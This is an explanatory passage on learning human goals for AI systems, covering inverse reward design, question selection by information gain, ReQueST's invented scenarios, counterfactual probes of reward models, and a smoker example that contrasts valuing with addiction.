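$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,V^*(\tilde r)\big)$$

where $V^*(\tilde r)$ is how much of her true reward $r^*$ the robot would earn in the training environment by following $\tilde r$. Since that environment has no lava, $V^*$ is the same whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The method therefore leaves all three possibilities open.

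Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot safe. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each move subtracts 1. The direct route takes four moves and crosses lava, and a detour takes eight. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route averages 6 points and the detour 2, so a robot that goes by the average crosses the lava. A cautious planner compares the worst plausible results, which are −4 and 2, and takes the detour. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with this kind of planning, their simulated robots avoided lava that the designer had not foreseen. But the same robot would also avoid a harmless shortcut of a kind Alice never mentioned.

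*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. It combines these rewards as evidence about a single goal.

The idea applies equally to a patient who signs a form asking for every available treatment. If she was thinking of a curable infection, the form is good evidence of what she wants for an infection, but weak evidence of what she wants in her last weeks of life. A doctor can't resolve this by being cautious, because the patient might dread either being treated or not being treated.

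### Choosing the question that separates rival goals

When a stated goal leaves something open, the obvious next step is to ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward until it picks the right ticket from a sample, a 7-dollar nonstop flight. She has forgotten to account for overnight flights, but she can't tell this from the sample, and the next time the assistant books her a cheap overnight flight.

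Their method would instead ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that picks a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that picks an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is her first choice, but if she chooses the second reward function, the method infers that avoiding a night flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her.

To choose a question, the method calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the true reward:

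$$I = H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r}\,H[\text{answer}\mid r]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is high when the tester can't predict the answer. The second subtracts any unpredictability that would remain even if the tester knew the reward.

For the woman on day 50, with the two models equally probable, calling off the goal gives $I = 0.57$ nats, while watching another routine day gives 0.01. Asking which of two similar cafés she will have lunch in gives 0. She may be equally likely to choose either, which puts the first term at its maximum, but both models predict those same odds, so the second term cancels the first.

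Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features and on a navigation task. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did. Questions chosen by the formula led to substantially better decisions still.

However, the answers came from simulated designers who made mistakes exactly as the method assumed. A real person may answer differently when she is tired, or misunderstand what a reward function would do. The formula also compares only the rewards on the tester's list. If the true reward is missing, good questions will lead the tester to a wrong reward more quickly.

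### Inventing situations for people to judge

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method that constructs the situations itself. They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In ordinary situations, such as when one track is empty, people who want to minimise harm and people who refuse to cause it agree about what to do. The two groups disagree only when there are people on both tracks and more of them are in the train's path.

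The method, called ReQueST, first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It then invents a sequence of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how informative the sequence would be, $p$ is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and $\lambda$ determines how realistic it has to be. There are four versions of $J$, which look for:

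- sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- sequences with very high predicted reward, in case the reward model is wrong to like them;
- sequences with very low predicted reward, which are often dangerous and rare in the data;
- sequences unlike any the user has already judged.

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model then trains on the labels and the cycle repeats. An agent acts on the learned reward only after this process.

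In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so real behaviour rarely led there, but in the final test it started nearby. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on real behaviour recognised none of them, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. But when the agent started in the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. Invented situations help when the agent will face conditions unlike those in training, but otherwise they can waste the user's time.

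Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, and *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried it with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena, where an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Others spent ten hours judging invented video clips by drawing a curve of how well things were going at each moment.

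This led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. The contractors caused all the remaining falls by mistake as they explored. The finished agent typically collected two of the three apples, compared with all three for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The experiment shows that people can recognise danger in invented scenes well enough to train an agent. It shows less about whether researchers can discover what people want this way, because participants were told to draw high values near apples and negative values near the edge.

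### Changing one detail at a time

A tester can also change one detail of a question and see how the reward model's scores change. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad, and the reward model scores an encouraging answer 1.5 points above a cautious one. The tester then adds that her family can't come with her. If the gap only falls to 1.4, the model's prediction of how often people would prefer the encouraging answer drops only from 82% to 80%, so it is barely using a fact that could decide the matter.

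For a contrastive explanation, the tester works in the other direction and looks for a small change that reverses the preference. If a warmer tone puts the cautious answer ahead but news about her family doesn't, the tester has learned that the scores depend more on tone than on that news.

Recent work has used such changes to find faults and to correct them. In 2025, Liu and Ding replaced Centaur's instructions to test whether it was using them. In 2026, Luo and colleagues put back every object that a robot's instruction hadn't mentioned, and the reward for opening the wrong drawer disappeared. That worked because the instruction determined which drawer was right. Nothing comparable determines how much a family should count in a decision to move abroad, so the test can show that the family has no effect on the score, but not how large the effect should be.

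Contrasts can also help people understand a machine's goals. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot for which crossing mud carries the same penalty as three moves. People who see it take a two-move detour learn that mud carries a penalty, but they might then expect it to take a four-move detour as well. Seeing the robot drive through the mud instead corrects that mistake. In a user study, the researchers regularly tested people on new situations and chose further demonstrations to address their errors. This reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline.

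### How constructed situations can mislead

An invented situation may be too strange for people to judge. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that unrestricted searches produced sequences that users would struggle to understand, and ReQueST worked best when every sequence had to be physically possible. But in the trap experiment, the unrealistic sequences were essential. If a tester asks a farmer only about plausible offers for his land, the tester may never learn what the farmer would refuse, but the farmer's answer to an absurd offer may mean little.

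A method that invents situations may also miss the important one. In another of Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST did well, but the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten digits. In the trap experiment, it could query any position on the map. Both tests show that ReQueST can find informative cases within a known range, but they don't show that it can find a kind of situation the researchers left out.

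Even an event that researchers know about can appear too rarely in the invented cases for a model to learn from it well. Rahtz and colleagues found that only about 10 of their first 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. When people could only label moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model had to learn the task from those few clips alone, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple per attempt.

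Some dangers also come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over. Many decisive choices are similar, because a person can't sell the family farm a little at a time to find out how it feels.

Finally, people may not do what they say they would do in an imagined situation. Holt and Laury's participants were much less cautious when large sums of money were imaginary than when they were real. If the woman says on day 49 that she would stop working once the goal was off, the tester has learned only what she expects to do, so the ratio of 95 to 1 no longer applies. If 70% of people who work for a goal would say this, compared with 20% of people who work because they enjoy it, her answer favours the goal model by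 only 3.5 to 1.

### The smoker

A tester who could put a person in any situation and observe what they really did might still not learn what that person values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is merely addicted can predict the same behaviour in test after test.

| Probe | If he values smoking | If he is addicted |
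|---|---|---|
| The price doubles | He pays, because it is worth it to him | He pays, because he can't stop |
| A doctor warns him | He accepts the risk and smokes | He denies the risk and smokes |
| A treatment that always works becomes available | He has no use for it | He refuses it, convinced that he would relapse |

A better test might show whether Bob smokes because he values it or because he is addicted. Suppose he could pay today to make cigarettes unavailable to him next month, and that 30% of addicted smokers who don't value smoking would pay, compared with 2% of those who do value it. If Bob pays, the odds that he is addicted and doesn't value smoking rise by a factor of 15. If he refuses, they fall by a factor of only 1.4. A man in denial about his addiction will refuse, so the test is least useful for the possibility that makes Bob hard to understand.

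The difference matters to anyone trying to help Bob. Steinhardt and Evans would expect a good AI assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They don't consider this paternalistic, because the assistant would be respecting Bob's own values. But they doubt it is easy to express people's understanding of addiction as formal assumptions, or as a rule about which counterfactual predictions a theory must get right.

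### Reflection, testimony and mental processes

Steinhardt and Evans mention one reply, which is to give more weight to choices made after reflection. Bob's choice after a month without nicotine may deserve more weight than a thousand choices he makes while craving a cigarette.

The conditions for reflection are difficult to choose. A month in a clinic and a month among friends who smoke might lead Bob to different conclusions, and either might change what he wants instead of revealing it. Whoever decides which month counts has already made a judgement about Bob's values. Reflection can still be useful, because a conclusion he reached under many different conditions would be hard to dismiss, but no one has shown how often people reach the same conclusion in this way.

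If Bob says he wishes he didn't smoke, that is evidence about his goals that his purchase records don't contain. But he may say it because he thinks he should, and if he is in denial, he will say he enjoys every cigarette. Testimony is most useful when it contradicts a person's habits and is hard for him to admit.

There may also be no single true value to find. Bob prefers to smoke, in that he reliably does it, and he may also believe that he would prefer not to. Both could be facts about him, and a good model would include both. This avoids the search for a hidden preference, but an assistant would still have to decide which of the two to serve.

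Evidence about Bob's mental states could distinguish between theories that fit his actions equally well. If he felt a strong craving before each cigarette and little pleasure afterwards, addiction would look more likely. Craving alone wouldn't settle the matter, since people can also crave things they value, such as the company of someone they love. Steinhardt and Evans raise a similar question about a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Philosophers and neuroscientists might study the mental processes that preceded the blow to decide whether it reflects his values. Inverse reinforcement learning never observes those processes, so it can't learn how they relate to values, and someone has to specify the relationship.

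In Bob's case, an assistant can act reasonably without knowing whether he values smoking. An assistant that never offers him cigarettes but doesn't hide them either deprives him of little if he values smoking, and does little to encourage the habit if he doesn't. Many decisive choices have no such safe option. For example, a doctor whose patient's heart has stopped must either try to restart it or let the patient die.
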